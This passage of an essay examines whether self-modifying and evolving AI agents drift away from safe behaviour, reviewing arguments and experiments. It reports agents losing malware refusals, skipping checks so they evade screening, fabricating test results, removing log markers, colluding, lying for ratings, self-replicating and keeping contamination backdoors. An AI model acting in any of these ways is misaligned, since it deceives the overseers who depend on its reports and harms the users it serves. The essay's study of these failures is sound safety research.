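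Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this is "not without risk", but adds that breeders selected for visible traits for millennia without understanding genetics. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a breeder who overlooks a rare fault in a puppy has one dangerous dog, whereas the company has 1,000 agents with the same fault.

AI systems also have many selectors. A laboratory may choose docile models, but platforms can then favour the versions that hold users' attention, and criminals can favour those that are good at breaking into computers. Boudry says this is still breeding, with many breeders instead of one. Thousands of people produced the medieval crop varieties and dog breeds, and they selected for different traits because their tastes differed. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

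None of these comparisons quite fits the invented company's skill library, where agents choose which skills to copy. The company's engineers didn't train the agents to prefer risky skills, and the supplier may well have trained the model to be careful. But the engineers don't decide which skills spread, so the skills are in a similar position to house cats, which Human Progress calls only partly domesticated because most of them roam unsupervised.

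Boudry's objection is therefore stronger against Hendrycks than against the drift argument. Hendrycks's argument depends on selection producing agents that seek power and resist control, and Boudry gives good reasons to doubt that breeding will do this. The drift argument requires only that selection keep versions nobody wanted, which breeding can easily do, as GenProg's empty list shows.

The two sides agree more about AI that reproduces without supervision. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They say this is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry expects that such AI will get loose eventually, and that attempts to eradicate it would select for the versions best at evading them. He doubts this would end the world, because computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus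 software for decades and neither has won for good.

In a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania considers cases between deliberate breeding and evolution in the wild. He calls software populations that evolve without general intelligence "digital proto-life", and imagines three of them. "Lamarck" consists of coding agents that modify themselves, "Remora" of companion chatbots that seek resources, and "Mycelium" of trading bots that operate through legally registered companies. In these scenarios, software accumulates computing budgets, emotional influence over users, and legal leverage. Ulrich calls his method exploratory, so the scenarios illustrate how selection might work through markets and are not evidence that it will. They are closer to drift than the 2018 AI weeds scenario is, because the programs can do harm without filling up computer memory.

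### The claim that no correction could be enough

The systems theorist Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen make a much stronger claim than Hendrycks. They argue that AI able to maintain itself completely, including the factories that make its chips, would evolve in ways that nothing could correct and cause human extinction.

Ellen gives the steps in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. Hardware wears out, so such a system must keep producing its own parts. The parts and the code in them vary, and variants become more common if they affect their surroundings in ways that help similar parts last or multiply. Over time the system changes the environment to suit hardware, which needs and tolerates conditions that would kill people. Landry estimates that ecosystem-wide extinction would follow in less than 500 years.

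The argument doesn't require many competing agents. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen argues that even a single worldwide AI would consist of many replaceable parts, and that selection could act among them.

One objection is that selection requires variation, and digital copying can be almost free of error. A commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* imagines a large population of identical copies that check one another's entire software and shut down any copy that differs. Ellen replies that such methods catch flipped bits but do not extend to more ambiguous faults, such as a neural network's hallucinations.

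The objection fails for the invented company for a simpler reason: its agents vary because they edit themselves on purpose. In its summary of the work on evolvable AI, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. A checksum can confirm that an agent has an exact copy of the test-skipping skill, but not that the skill is a good one. Exact copying makes the problem worse, because the skill never decays.

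Ellen also argues that anyone who denies that AI would evolve must assume that none of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage. This is a good argument that some selection would occur, but it doesn't show that selection would defeat correction. In the worked example, the skippers have a 20% advantage, and screening that removes one in six of them cancels it.

Landry and Ellen therefore need a reason why correction must always fall short. They say a system can't detect and control most of the physical effects of its own parts. This is plausible for some effects, but they would have to show that the effects it misses include fatal ones, and that these grow faster than the system can learn to find them. The 500-year estimate comes with reasons, such as the fast production of hardware, but no calculation. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, also limits it to fully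 self-sufficient machine ecosystems, but people still build and power the invented company's computers.

### Gates on variation, and who pays for them

A company does not have to wait for bad versions to spread before it removes them. It can put a gate in front of the library, so that a new version can't spread until somebody has approved it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose signed versions that the developer can revoke, records of each version's descent, and a ban on unsupervised deployment by the system itself. They would first have developers check for five properties that together make an evolutionary loop:

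- the system can create new instances of itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- it has ways to vary them, such as rewriting or merging
- something rewards some versions over others
- it has access to an outside environment, such as a browser or cloud computers

The invented company has at least four of the five. This kind of gate would have prevented most of its trouble, provided the person who signed off understood what the skill did.

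No gate works equally well against every variant. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control of evolving AI to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria, and Ellen argues that error correction leaves the undetectable variants to grow. The worked example can show how this happens. Suppose again that screening removes a quarter of the copies that skip the check, but that 1% of the skippers do so in a form that the screening never recognises. The shares of agents that run the check are then:

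| Round | No screening | Screening that removes a quarter of skippers | The same, but 1% of skippers are undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 14% | 74% | 71% |
| 20 | 3% | 89% | 67% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 96% | 29% |

With the undetectable 1%, the share of agents that run the check climbs to about 74% by round 14 and then falls. An engineer who reviewed the screening after ten rounds would conclude that it was working, and it would be working against the ordinary skippers. By round 30, nearly 70% of all agents are undetectable skippers, up from five in 1,000 at the start. The engineers might prevent this by improving the screening in the meantime, but they would need to know what to look for.

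Competition between companies affects how good the gates are. A company whose agents all run the check succeeds on 50% of its tasks, and a rival whose agents all skip it succeeds on 60%. If customers move to the more successful company, the rival grows and the first company shrinks, by the same arithmetic that applied to agents. Neither company can screen the other. This is the strongest part of Hendrycks's case, because a careful developer can control its own agents completely and still lose its customers to a careless one.

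Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues the opposite: AI companies are racing towards better alignment, meaning models that behave as people intend. Newer models score better on alignment tests, and the pressure to release them has given companies a reason to build better alignment tools. The scores suggest that competition can reward good behaviour, but they measure only behaviour that somebody thought to test, which is what a company can most easily advertise.

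Customers notice at once if a chatbot insults them, but an untested repair may take months to break, and until then it counts as a success. Suppose that a fifth of the rival's apparently successful repairs fail later, while the careful company's all hold. The rival's true success rate is then 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%, slightly below the careful company's 50%. Competition would then favour the check, but only if customers learned of the failures and traced them to the right company before the careful one went out of business or dropped its check.

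## Experiments on whether safe behaviour survives self-modification

In the worked example, invented numbers determined how fast the safety check disappeared. Researchers have measured what happens to safe behaviour in real systems. They usually test an agent, let it change itself for some number of rounds, and then repeat the test.

A worse second score can come from unprovoked decline, in which safety falls while the agent does ordinary work or trains on ordinary tasks, or from contamination, in which somebody feeds the agent material intended to make it worse. Only unprovoked decline directly supports the third premise, that changes add up to a departure nobody chose. Experiments on contamination can still show how long a fault lasts once an agent has it.

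### Agents that learned from ordinary work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for unprovoked decline in systems that changed their memory, weights, tools or workflow. Their main before-and-after results were:

| System | What it could change | Length of the test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent, a coding agent | Its memory | 3 rounds | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
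| Absolute Zero, a coding model with 7 billion weights | Its weights | One course of self-training | Malware requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| The same, with 14 billion weights | Its weights | One course of self-training | Malware requests refused | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen | Its weights | One course of self-training | Risky tasks completed unsafely | 39.5% | 55.3% |
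| AFlow, which rearranges the steps of an agent's work | Its workflow | 20 rounds | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The largest fall in refusals occurred without a change to any model. SE-Agent worked on 50 bug-fixing problems over three rounds and saved notes on the strategies that had succeeded. The researchers then asked it to write 160 pieces of malicious software, a task unrelated to the notes. The agent refused 159 of these requests without the notes and 87 with them. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33, and the other 40 responses given with the notes were neither refusals nor successes.

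However, the researchers changed SE-Agent's instructions as well as its memory. In the first test, the prompt only described it as a helpful coding assistant. In the second, the prompt also encouraged it to use its earlier successes to complete the current task, which it should have refused. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat the memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose to 107. The wording therefore probably explains part of the fall in refusals, and the comparison can't show how much the notes alone would have reduced them. A company might well introduce saved notes with similar wording, so the combined effect would still matter in practice.

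The Absolute Zero tests avoided this problem, because the prompt stayed the same. An Absolute Zero model writes coding tasks for itself, solves them and trains on the results. On HarmBench, a broader set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four models tested. The researchers also measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and it declined gradually, as the drift model does with a steady bias and little correction. But these models were a poor test of whether good safety training lasts, since the two in the table already failed to refuse about two-thirds of malware requests.

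SEAgent, which is unrelated to SE-Agent, sets its own curriculum of increasingly difficult computer tasks and trains on its failures. After training, it would carry out openly harmful instructions that it would have refused before. When a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers, the trained agent opened an image editor and began. Its rate of unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Each of the ten categories had only about 14 cases, so the overall rise from 39.5% to 55.3% is better evidence than the change in any single category.

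After 20 rounds of optimisation for ordinary programming problems, AFlow's best workflow made three separate attempts at each task and had a model choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that the model tended to choose the more detailed answer, which for a malware request was often the more harmful one. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow refused only when all three attempts were refusals, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8%. The researchers measured 5.6%. Repeated attempts at one request are rarely independent, so the close match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows how a system can lose most of its refusals while its model stays as willing to refuse as before.

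The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had adopted the same technique. An engineer at the invented company would probably approve such an edit.

Shao and colleagues also found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases, on average across eight models. That is a poor result, but there is no earlier score to compare it with, so it doesn't measure a decline.

### Shortcuts that paid off

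In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested agents whose prompts contained a growing history of past choices and rewards. This history was the only part of the agents that changed during a test, so deleting it would have undone the whole effect.

In one test, a small model attempted mathematics problems either directly, losing 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, losing 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth the extra 0.5 units only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2) on an easy problem, or 10 points (0.5/5.0) on a hard one. An agent trying to earn as much as possible would usually use the tool only on hard problems.

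After five rounds of easy problems, a version that the researchers had trained to use the tool cut its tool use on hard problems from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Han and colleagues describe this kind of drift as self-interested, but at the experiment's own prices, the agent's average earnings per hard problem fell from about 2.5 units to about 2.0. The agent seems to have learned a sensible lesson from easy problems and applied it to hard ones, where it didn't hold, much as the invented company's agents extended the test-skipping rule from ten lines to fifty. However, tool use is only a loose stand-in for safety.

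In a second test, researchers gave eight agents the chance to collude after training them not to. In a typical version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while the other agents kept what they had. After each round, all eight agents saw everyone's choices. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged more agents to collude, and collusion rose over the three rounds. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged them, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

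With a threshold of four, the more effective of two training methods reduced the initial rate of collusion from 76.8% to 35.7%. If eight agents each collude independently at that lower rate, at least four do so in about 31% of first rounds. Chance in the first round can therefore help determine whether a group moves towards collusion or away from it. The experiment was also narrow, because the agents were all copies of one small model and the researchers had built in the reward for breaking the rule.

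In another experiment, Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which seems to have been enough to change it. By round 60 it had come to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score fell sharply.

The timing deserves little weight because it comes from a single history with ten test requests. The paper also includes a rating prompt under which a simulated customer gives high marks only to an agent that lies about a product. If similar ratings produced the refund habit, the agent learned to do what its customers rewarded.

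### Faults that survive after tests find them

A decline in safety would matter less if systems dropped an unsafe version as soon as a test exposed it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether systems do this (the lead author is not the Zhang of the Darwin Gödel Machine). They had models repeatedly edit small programs that check whether a user has permission to do something, while the models themselves stayed the same. The researchers asked for lower running costs or clearer code, and never asked for weaker checks.

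In one experiment, three models spent four generations making a correct program cheaper, and every version had to pass all the tests. One way to save money was to check a user's permission once, store the result, and check again only when the version number on the user's access token changed. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, which lets one user act on permission borrowed from another. If the lender lost that permission, the borrower's version number stayed the same, so the program continued actions it should have stopped.

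Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now took unauthorised actions. Qwen3 Coder's programs remained correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's tended to fail by not completing permitted work. The original program, which asked every time, was still correct.

None of the 22 programs had failed a test before the rules changed. In each one, edits had removed a precaution that looked redundant under the old rules, and the outside change only exposed the loss. The invented company could have the same problem if its agents removed a slow check that mattered only for a product it had not yet launched.

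The second experiment used the archive functions of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, OpenEvolve. After the rules changed, new tests could identify the unsafe programs. But in 22 of 48 histories, selection by the old scores still ranked an unsafe program first after 100 edits, even though the archive also held a correct one. Refreshing the scores solved this problem on the original tests.

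An unsafe program can also survive when the rules stay the same. A common policy is to keep the current program if no proposed replacement passes the tests. This is sensible if the current program works, but it leaves a known fault in use if the current program has also failed. Across 432 recorded choices with full testing, this policy left 14 unsafe programs running, all from three lines of descent that Qwen3 Coder had edited.

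How much safety a system lost also depended on the task. Of 72 lineages of programs that handled user consent, only a third were safe after 12 generations when each edit started from the current version and full testing began at generation 4. Failures were rare in programs that managed login sessions or access to files.

Zhang and colleagues provide good evidence that an automatic system can find a fault without ending its use. They provide less evidence about how often this would happen elsewhere, because the programs were small, the permission rules were exact, and the researchers chose rule changes that could expose stored answers.

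### Contaminated benchmarks and Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied contamination in self-modifying coding agents. They had the agents improve themselves for a few generations on a benchmark that pushed them towards one kind of insecure code, then gave them neutral tasks that didn't require such code.

The experiments tested the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents. In 7 of 11 contaminated runs, the evolved agent wrote the insecure code in all 30 of its attempts at neutral tasks, and in the other four runs it never wrote it.

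The failures show that the attacks depend heavily on details outside an attacker's control. The Darwin Gödel Machine is told to make general improvements and discouraged from changes that suit one benchmark. Early trials under those instructions produced none of the tools that the attack required, so Roesner and Kohno rewrote the instructions before the main experiment. Even then, the attack worked with only one of three models. A second model wrote unsafe tools in one run but never used them, and a third, Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept its tools safe by default. The same Claude model wrote insecure code under the other two systems, which the researchers did not need to alter in this way. Several other kinds of insecure code had failed in early trials.

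The Self-Improving Coding Agent has three model reviewers that examine every proposed edit, and they approved the harmful ones. In one run, the agent identified its new instruction as bad security practice and proposed a milder one. The reviewers requested only simpler wording, and the harmful instruction remained.

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and continued evolving it on clean tasks. None lost the fault in the four to ten generations that followed. The insecure code works normally on ordinary tasks, so an agent that writes it scores as well as one that doesn't, and selection doesn't favour agents without the fault. A more general security benchmark didn't help either. Only tasks that the researchers designed with knowledge of the fault reduced it, and these tasks removed it completely in just one of the three systems.

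The paper takes its title from the Turing Award lecture that Ken Thompson gave in 1984. The lecture was about compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run. Programmers normally use an existing compiler to build the next one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. One inserts a back door whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords at login. The other inserts both additions whenever the compiler translates another compiler.

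Once such a compiler is in use, someone can delete every trace of the trick from the source code, and the next compiler will still contain it because the old one puts it back. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," since a programmer could read every line of clean source code and still end up with a back door.

A self-modifying agent is like Thompson's compiler in that each version writes the next. Starting again with clean tasks but keeping the contaminated agent is like feeding clean source code to a contaminated compiler. The agents' fault is less severe in two ways. Thompson's compiler reinserts the back door every time, while the agents' fault persisted because nothing removed it. The fault was also visible as text or code in the harness, where a person who knew what to look for could have found it. A fault that reached the weights would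 be closer to Thompson's case.

These results don't show that such faults arise without an attacker. But further improvement can leave a harmful edit in place, whether an attacker or a well-meaning agent made it.

### The claim that a closed society cannot stay safe

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much more general argument that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and keep its safety constant all at once. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents.

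The theory treats safety as a match between two probability distributions. The first, π*, describes how often each possible output should appear by human standards of safety, and it puts nearly all its probability on safe outputs. The second describes what the society actually produces. In each round, the agents generate a finite sample of outputs, possibly filter it by their own criteria, and retrain only on the result. Isolation means that the agents receive no new information about π*.

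If Θₜ stands for the state of all the agents after round *t*, isolation gives the chain

π* → Θ₀ → Θ₁ → Θ₂ → …

Each state depends on human standards only through the state before it. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, then says that

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

where I measures how much the agents' state reveals about π*. (This makes sense only if π* is uncertain, because nothing can carry information about a constant.) The idea is familiar from photocopying. A copy of a copy can lose detail from the original but can't recover it.

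The inequality rules out a gain in information but doesn't require a loss. A society that preserved everything relevant to safety would satisfy it with equality. Information also doesn't determine conduct, since an agent can know exactly what people consider safe and do something else.

Wang and colleagues' step from "cannot grow" to "falls" relies on the samples being finite. Suppose that a particular safe response appears on average once in 1,000 outputs, and the agents retrain on 1,000 outputs. The chance that the sample contains no example of it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the sample contains none, the next round of training doesn't directly reinforce that response. The agents may still keep it, because models can retain behaviour that is missing from their latest training data. But over many rounds, a society of agents that learns only from its own outputs risks losing rare safe responses.

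This makes decline plausible under the paper's assumptions, but they are strict. If an engineer rejects an edit, a customer complains about a dangerous fault, or a supplier retrains the model to be more careful, information about human standards comes in and the chain no longer holds. The paper calls for external oversight. Its evidence from Moltbook is mainly qualitative, and it describes that community as open-ended, listing it separately from two closed systems the researchers also tested.

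But contact with the outside world is not enough by itself. Suppose the invented company's agents learn only from how quickly jobs finish. They receive fresh data every minute, but none of it distinguishes a safe repair from an unsafe one, so they are close to isolated with respect to safety.

For systems that do have a check, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reaches a less absolute conclusion. It considers a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change, and requires the total risk to stay finite while the gate keeps accepting useful changes indefinitely. A gate that wrongly accepts a constant 1% of unsafe changes will almost certainly let one through eventually. If its error rate on the *n*th unsafe change is instead 1%/n², the error rates add up to less than 1.7% however long the process continues. The paper proves that under some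 conditions no gate can become that strict without also rejecting nearly every improvement, and it constructs gates that can do so under other conditions.

### Results in the other direction

Some of the same experiments found no decline. Roesner and Kohno ran eight control evolutions on clean benchmarks, and none of the resulting agents' 240 attempts at neutral tasks contained the insecure code. This is direct evidence against the idea that self-modifying coding agents inevitably get worse, but it covers only one kind of fault and at most 12 generations.

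Han and colleagues also had groups of eight agents bargain over a number for six rounds. Some agents had orders to push the number up, and the others had orders to push it down. Agents based on GPT-4.1-mini or an ordinary version of Qwen3-4B broke these orders increasingly often. Agents based on a version of Qwen3-4B with extra training to follow its role rarely broke them throughout. The same kind of training gave little protection in the collusion test, so its success may depend on how much agents gain from breaking the rule.

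Zhang and colleagues report the best case for safe improvement. When they applied the full tests from the start, all their programs were correct after 12 generations, and the cost of running them had fallen by more than 43% on average. That figure leaves out the cost of the tests, which could exceed the savings for a program used only briefly.

Automated improvement can also make an agent behave better. One line of Darwin Gödel Machine agents began to fabricate fewer test results, though another agent cheated on the same measure. Both were responding to a score for honesty, whereas most of the agents whose behaviour got worse had no such score.

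Supervision also seems to help. Roesner and Kohno cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which even limited simulated human supervision substantially reduced the loss of safety during self-evolution.

These experiments are more useful for identifying the conditions under which safety falls than for estimating how likely it is to fall. Most of the researchers set out to find a failure, and some adjusted their tasks until one was possible, so the ratio of positive to negative results is not a probability. Safety fell most clearly when the evaluator rewarded something else, such as solved programming problems, and the test that would have caught the change did not affect which version survived.

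### Lost refusals and new goals

The tests also measured different kinds of departure from safe behaviour. In the malware tests, a person asks for something harmful and the agent no longer refuses. Such an agent is more useful to a criminal, but it has not acquired a purpose of its own. Nobody asks for malware at the invented company, so the agents there could lose nearly all their refusals without any visible change in their work. The loss would matter when an attacker or a careless employee made a harmful request.

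The refund agent and the colluding agents come closer to having new goals, because they began to break a rule to pursue ratings or profits, but the simulated environment had supplied those rewards. None of these experiments shows an agent developing a goal that neither its training nor its surroundings encouraged. Some of the more alarming conclusions people draw from the drift argument depend on agents developing such goals, though the argument itself does not.

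The experiments were also small compared with the situation the argument describes. Most tested a single agent or a single line of descent, and few ran for more than 20 rounds. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, likewise finds limited evidence on whether safety survives when later versions inherit changes to the improvement procedure.

Of the tests with detailed results, Han and colleagues' groups of eight most resemble a network. They ran for three to six rounds, whereas the invented company's library receives 1,000 edits a week.

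## Whether a system would keep its goals when it rewrites itself

In many of those experiments, safety fell because the evaluator rewarded something other than safety. The fourth premise of the drift argument is that nothing in the systems themselves, including their tests and goals, prevents this. The strongest argument against drift is that an agent which judges each rewrite by its current goals has a reason to reject any rewrite that would change those goals.

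### Omohundro's argument

The best-known argument that a system would keep its goals comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, in print 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is to preserve their goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it.

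Suppose one of the invented company's agents has the goal of making repairs that hold up. In this theory, having a goal means only that the agent picks the action with the highest expected score on a measure called its utility function. The agent now finishes 80 repairs a week, and 76 of them hold up. A proposed rewrite would change its goal to finishing as many repairs as possible. The rewritten agent would finish 100 a week, but only 60 would hold up.

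The rewritten agent would do well by its own measure. But the agent deciding whether to accept the rewrite still uses the old measure, so it compares 60 with 76 and refuses. If real agents worked like this, they would resist every edit that threatened their goals, without any engineer having to review it.

However, the argument is about goals, and an agent's behaviour can drift while its goal stays the same. The company's test-skipping skill did not change any agent's goal. An agent whose goal is to finish repairs quickly would adopt the skill because of that goal, and would still have the same goal after the limit rose from ten lines to fifty. Keeping the same goal therefore prevents drift only to the extent that the goal covers what the engineers approved.

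### Three ways to value the future

Hibbard (2011) put part of the argument into mathematics in *Model-based Utility Functions*, showing that, under some usual assumptions, agents that can modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) found in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that this result depends on how an agent calculates the value of its future.

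In their model, an agent acts at each step and can also replace its utility function or its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The agent needs a utility function to score the future and a prediction of how it will act. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they fill in these two items:

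| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects future actions to come from | Effect on self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have at the time | Either its present or its modified policy | Seeks a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its modified policy | Makes only harmless changes |

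One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. With invented numbers, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.5 per step by playing properly, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After typing the command, it would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.05 per step by the original measure, for a total of 0.5.

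The hedonistic agent values the future as its modified self would, at 1 per step. It expects 10 if it types the command and 5 if it doesn't, so it types it. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as before, so it expects 5 in both cases and may type the command or not. The realistic agent expects 0.5 if it types the command and 5 if it doesn't, so it leaves its goal alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of a realistic agent acts as well by the original utility function as the original agent would have. In their proof, a version that acts optimally won't choose a successor that would do worse in some situation it might meet, because that choice would lower its own expected total utility. The successor therefore also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to the version after it.

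Hibbard showed that at least one of an agent's best plans involves no self-modification, but an equally good plan might still involve it. His result holds even for ignorant agents. The later theorem covers all of a realistic agent's best plans. It also allows useful rewrites, such as one that saves computing time and leaves behaviour essentially the same.

The theorem requires a great deal of the agent, though:

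- It chooses optimally from the start.
- It knows which of its actions will modify it and how the modified version will behave.
- Neither its utility nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications themselves.

The result is good for people only if the original utility function also captures what they want. Everitt and colleagues say that they tacitly assume this, and that their definition of realistic agents makes the agents' good performance "nearly tautological". The theorem is therefore not evidence that real agents fit the definition.

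 It describes what such an agent would do if somebody built one.

It would be hard to build a system that can foresee the effects of rewriting itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, where it can model everything in detail and doesn't need to reason about itself. A real agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside that world and include the agent itself.

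The theorem also does not rule out an agent that would never change its utility function but would alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent that removed the log markers did something closer to this, because it changed the evidence but not the scoring rule.

### The Gödel machine

A designer could require proof instead of trusting an agent's predictions, as Jürgen Schmidhuber did for the Gödel machine. The machine may rewrite any part of its own source code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future utility. The proof uses the machine's current utility function, so a rewrite that would undermine its current goal fails the test.

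To prove anything about a rewrite, the machine needs axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe its code, its hardware and the world it works in. A proof is only as reliable as these descriptions. In the experiment with permission checks, the optimised programs were correct until the rules on delegated permission changed, so they would also have passed a proof based on the old rules.

Few useful edits to a coding agent allow such a proof, because nobody has axioms for how a language model will respond to a new prompt. Practical systems use benchmark tests instead. The Gödel machine is still relevant because it is the most careful self-modifying system anyone has proposed, and even this kind of agent has trouble approving its successors.

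### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles that repeat across a floor. The difficulty appears when an agent acts only on proofs and wants a successor that does the same:

1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. The successor would follow the same rule with the same theory.
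2. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't yet know what they will be.
3. It can reason about them in general. Whatever the successor does, T will contain a proof that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action really is safe, the agent needs to know that whatever T proves safe is safe.
5. It would have to prove this within T, the only theory it has.

Löb's theorem blocks the last step. Write □P for "T proves P". The theorem applies to any theory that can express ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. It states that

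if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. For example, if T is consistent, it can't prove 0 = 1, so it also can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1 is true". A consistent T therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are sound.

An agent can vouch for its successor's judgement that an edit is safe only if it could already prove the edit safe itself, which defeats the purpose of leaving decisions to a successor. The same problem arises if the successor is an exact copy of the agent, or the same agent a day later.

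The obstacle limits what one agent can prove about another. A successor that nobody can certify may still behave well forever.

One partial remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound. But each successor's theory then has to be weaker than the last. An agent that started with 100 progressively weaker theories could approve 100 successors. It would run out in almost two years at one rewrite a week, or in about 17 hours at the 1,000 edits a week that the company's library receives.

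Another remedy is to prove only particular facts about a program, for example that a file viewer never writes to a file. Engineers do this routinely, and it doesn't require them to prove that all of their mathematics is sound. Such proofs can protect individual properties through many edits, but they can't cover a property that nobody has managed to define, such as good judgement about which repairs need testing.

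A more ambitious approach replaces proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The paper uses this observation to sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer modifying itself.

Their simplest result assumes that only outward behaviour affects the agent's success. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan then produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole plan in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee.

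A further result deals with that case, but only under added conditions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not trigger another self-modification. The agent must also estimate the value of its best later action as accurately as if it knew what the action was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe the limits on self-modification as severe and the proofs as mathematical sketches.

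They also expect some limits to remain in any realistic version, because an agent will never have seen all the consequences of a permanent change to itself and so cannot learn from experience whether the change was good. The company's engineers have the same problem with a skill that stays in the library indefinitely.

### When a better score makes later learning harder

An agent could harm itself even if it correctly proved that an edit to itself would raise its utility immediately. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider an agent that makes every edit for which it has such a proof. (The lead author is not the Wang of the Moltbook paper.) They describe a "utility-learning tension", in which an edit that raises utility immediately also damages the conditions the agent needs for learning.

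One example is a program that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, a weighted sum of powers of x. The program may raise the highest power by one whenever that increases its utility. A higher power allows a more complicated boundary between the classes, so the program can fit its training examples at least as well as before.

With 20 examples and powers up to 19, the program can match any labels, even the results of 20 coin flips, so a perfect score on those examples gives no assurance about the next one. Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Here it is one more than the highest power.

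The same thing can happen with human corrections. Suppose the company's engineers label 20 repairs to show which ones needed testing. A sufficiently flexible agent could memorise all 20 labels and so appear to have learned which repairs need testing, yet still misjudge the next one.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that modifies itself keeps a standard learning guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of all the rules it could reach, taken together. The guarantee is that enough examples, whatever their source, will with high probability bring the learner close to the best rule available to it. A limit on each version of the agent alone is not enough, because many simple versions can add up to a very flexible collection.

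The paper proposes two gates to stay within the limit. An edit must reduce errors on separate test data by a set margin, and it must keep the agent's flexibility below a cap that depends on the amount of data. The skill that skips tests might pass both, since neither gate checks whether the edit is safe.

The theorem is also less alarming than it may sound. It assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed source, which isn't true of agents whose work keeps changing. And a system that loses a guarantee covering every possible source of data may still be able to learn. Large neural networks often learn well even though they are flexible enough to memorise enormous amounts of data.

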